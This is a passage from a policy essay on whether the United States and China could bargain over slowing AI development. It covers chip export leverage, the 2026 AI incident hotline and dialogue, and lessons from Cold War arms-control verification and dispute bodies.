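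Amodei's plan relies mostly on shared fear to bring rivals in. He told CBS News that a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons was probably achievable because "even the Chinese don't want that". Noah Smith, an economics writer, thinks China first needs to be "properly scared" of AI in general, in the words of the subtitle of Smith (2026), *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Shared fear can motivate rivals without threats, but nobody can produce it when a plan needs it. According to Betz (2026), *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Amodei has also said he would back a full pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. A week earlier he had called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

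The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore threaten to throttle China's AI, then drop the threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down. Chips and chipmaking machines are the obvious things to withhold. Amodei would withhold them anyway, so under his plan China gains no chips by agreeing.

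| Proposal | What the rival gets for holding back | What it faces otherwise | What somebody has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Rivals leave its projects alone | Sabotage, possibly war | Whether a project is a bid for dominance |
| Aschenbrenner's offer | A share of benefits and a promise of safety | A superintelligent America | Whether it has given up its project |
| Amodei's third step | America slows down too | America keeps advancing | Whether it has really slowed |
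| Salib and Goldstein's deal | America slows down and drops its threat | Throttling | Whether it has really slowed |

Salib and Goldstein's point about second place matters a great deal for the terms of an agreement. If Chinese models are nine months behind and both countries agree to work at half speed, China would still be nine months of normal work behind, and that work would now take it 18 months. Under a shared ceiling on capability, like the one Altman and Brockman called for in November, the Americans would reach the ceiling first and wait while China caught up. The two would then be level until both agreed to raise it. China should much prefer the ceiling, but the United States would lose the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

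Washington and Moscow had a similar problem with missiles. Their 1972 agreement let the Soviet Union keep more launchers than the United States, which many in Congress disliked. In 1974 Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev settled on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers each, which was easier to defend at home than an unequal one. An equal AI ceiling might have the same appeal, if the two sides could agree on how to measure capability.

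### How much pressure America could apply

The throttling threat has lost credibility since 2025. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced chips to China that August in return for 15% of the revenue, after Trump first asked for 20%. In December, the administration also allowed sales of the H200, a stronger chip. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis found that Trump did not seem to have received anything from China for that decision. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that the US would trade the controls for money rather than for safety commitments.

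China is also making itself less vulnerable to chip restrictions. According to the same Carnegie analysis, Beijing had signalled that it would make customers keep using Huawei's products, with foreign chips filling the gaps. China began building its own supply chain long before the American restrictions. But Huawei still produces a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, so a serious threat to restrict chips would hurt China for some years.

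China can also make threats of its own. In October 2025 it announced broad limits on exports of rare earths, the metals manufacturers need for magnets in cars and weapons, and agreed to suspend them after Trump and Xi reached a trade truce later that month. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (The National Interest, 2025) attributed the change in American chip policy to fear of trade disruption. A president who held back China's AI would have to accept the damage to American factories, and one who thinks the risk of catastrophe is a hoax would not do so for the sake of a slowdown.

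### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two governments had one earlier agreement to build on. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not an AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Neither side gave up anything by agreeing, since neither wanted a machine to make that decision.

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May 2026 with AI on the agenda. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had named two risks for them to discuss: the use of AI as a weapon and runaway AI. Mark Beall, who wants a deal, was in Beijing around then, talking to Communist Party advisers and the heads of AI laboratories. In an opinion column for Townhall, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he describes telling a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile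 crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Others who offer Beijing a deal modelled on the Cold War will probably meet the same objection.

By September the administration was less receptive to slowing down. On the 8th, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quoted him but wanted the administration to explore the idea with China anyway. Its proposals included a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns, an agreed definition of a threat serious enough to justify slowing down, and a working group with a set meeting date.

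American officials had been preparing a "notification mechanism", similar to the phone, through which each country would warn the other of serious AI incidents, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026). Trump had still not decided whether to approve it four days before Xi's state visit, according to Lawrence and Nitzberg's *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (2026).

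Trump did approve it. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) called the summit short on breakthroughs.

The two governments used different names for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence" and called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese text, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The difference in names is harmless in itself, but a definition of an incident will be harder to translate.

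Both governments said the next exchange would take place in November 2026, and the leaders planned to meet twice more before the end of the year, at summits in China and the United States. In September they announced an agreement to create a channel. The passages on AI leave out what would count as an incident, how quickly one side must report it, and who would answer.

The American government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn anyone. Until the Super Intelligence Force's reporting system works, the hotline would carry only what companies chose to disclose.

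Earlier hotlines between China and the United States suggest that calls may go unanswered in a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from the American defence secretary. The Soviet Union and the United States set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the 1967 Middle East war. They may have answered because the missile crisis had recently frightened them.

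A working hotline would help deterrence as well as bargaining. A government whose training run had collapsed could ask whether the other side was responsible, and might believe the answer.

### Would a bargain need an institution?

A hotline needs little more than officials who answer it and some agreement about when to call. The United States and China could also agree, without inspectors, to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons. Governments banned the weapons that way in 1972, though the Soviet Union then ran a huge secret germ weapons programme for about two decades. A slowdown in AI development needs much more, because cheating is hard to detect and could give one side a decisive advantage.

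The American-Soviet arms treaties show how two rivals ended up creating joint arrangements to check compliance. The 1972 missile agreements relied on satellites for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's, but the two governments still set up a Standing Consultative Commission, which met in Geneva to deal with complaints. The 1987 treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles covered weapons small enough to hide, so it let American inspectors live outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah, to watch what came out of the gates.

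A pacing deal would resemble the 1987 treaty more than the 1972 agreements, since satellites can't tell what a chip is doing. Methods for checking chips and training runs are still unfinished. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The institute wants Washington to use the new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare for verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification tools would let the two countries slow down without trusting each other naively. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai also noted that Anthropic's proposed conditional pause would depend on verification and on both countries taking part.

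Somebody would also have to settle disputes. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, that breached the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking satellites. The two governments argued for six years before Moscow admitted the violation, which would be much too long for a dispute about a training run. A commission with two members and no judge can only talk until one of them gives way or leaves, as the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

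A treaty like that, with inspectors, agreed thresholds and a commission, would be an institution with two members. It would avoid some of the complaints about the UN, because no bloc of small states could outvote the founders and each would have its own skilled people. But the two vetoes would cause gridlock, and China would hold half the power from the first day. Anyone who rejects a UN inspectorate mainly because China might influence it has to explain why this treaty would be better.

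The agreement would also have to take in more countries as their developers caught up, which Scher and colleagues expected within a couple of years. When the United States and the Soviet Union tried to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, they handed the inspections to the IAEA, an international agency that most governments were more willing to let in than American or Soviet inspectors. Two AI powers that wanted to inspect data centres in India, France or the Gulf would also have to choose between sending their own inspectors and relying on an international agency.

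Aschenbrenner is hostile to treaties, but his offer would require someone to check indefinitely that every other country was keeping its side of the deal. That would be worldwide governance of AI, run by one government. Thiel fears a world authority without rivals, so he ought to dislike this at least as much as a UN agency, which members can leave. MAIM is the furthest of these plans from an institution, but Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to state their thresholds and open their data centres to some scrutiny. Rivals who did that regularly would soon want written rules.

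Most of these writers reject universal membership and UN voting more firmly than international rules. Ryan wants vulnerable countries to help set the standards, but under a bargain between Washington and Beijing, the two powers would agree on the standards first, then present them to those countries and ask them to admit inspectors.
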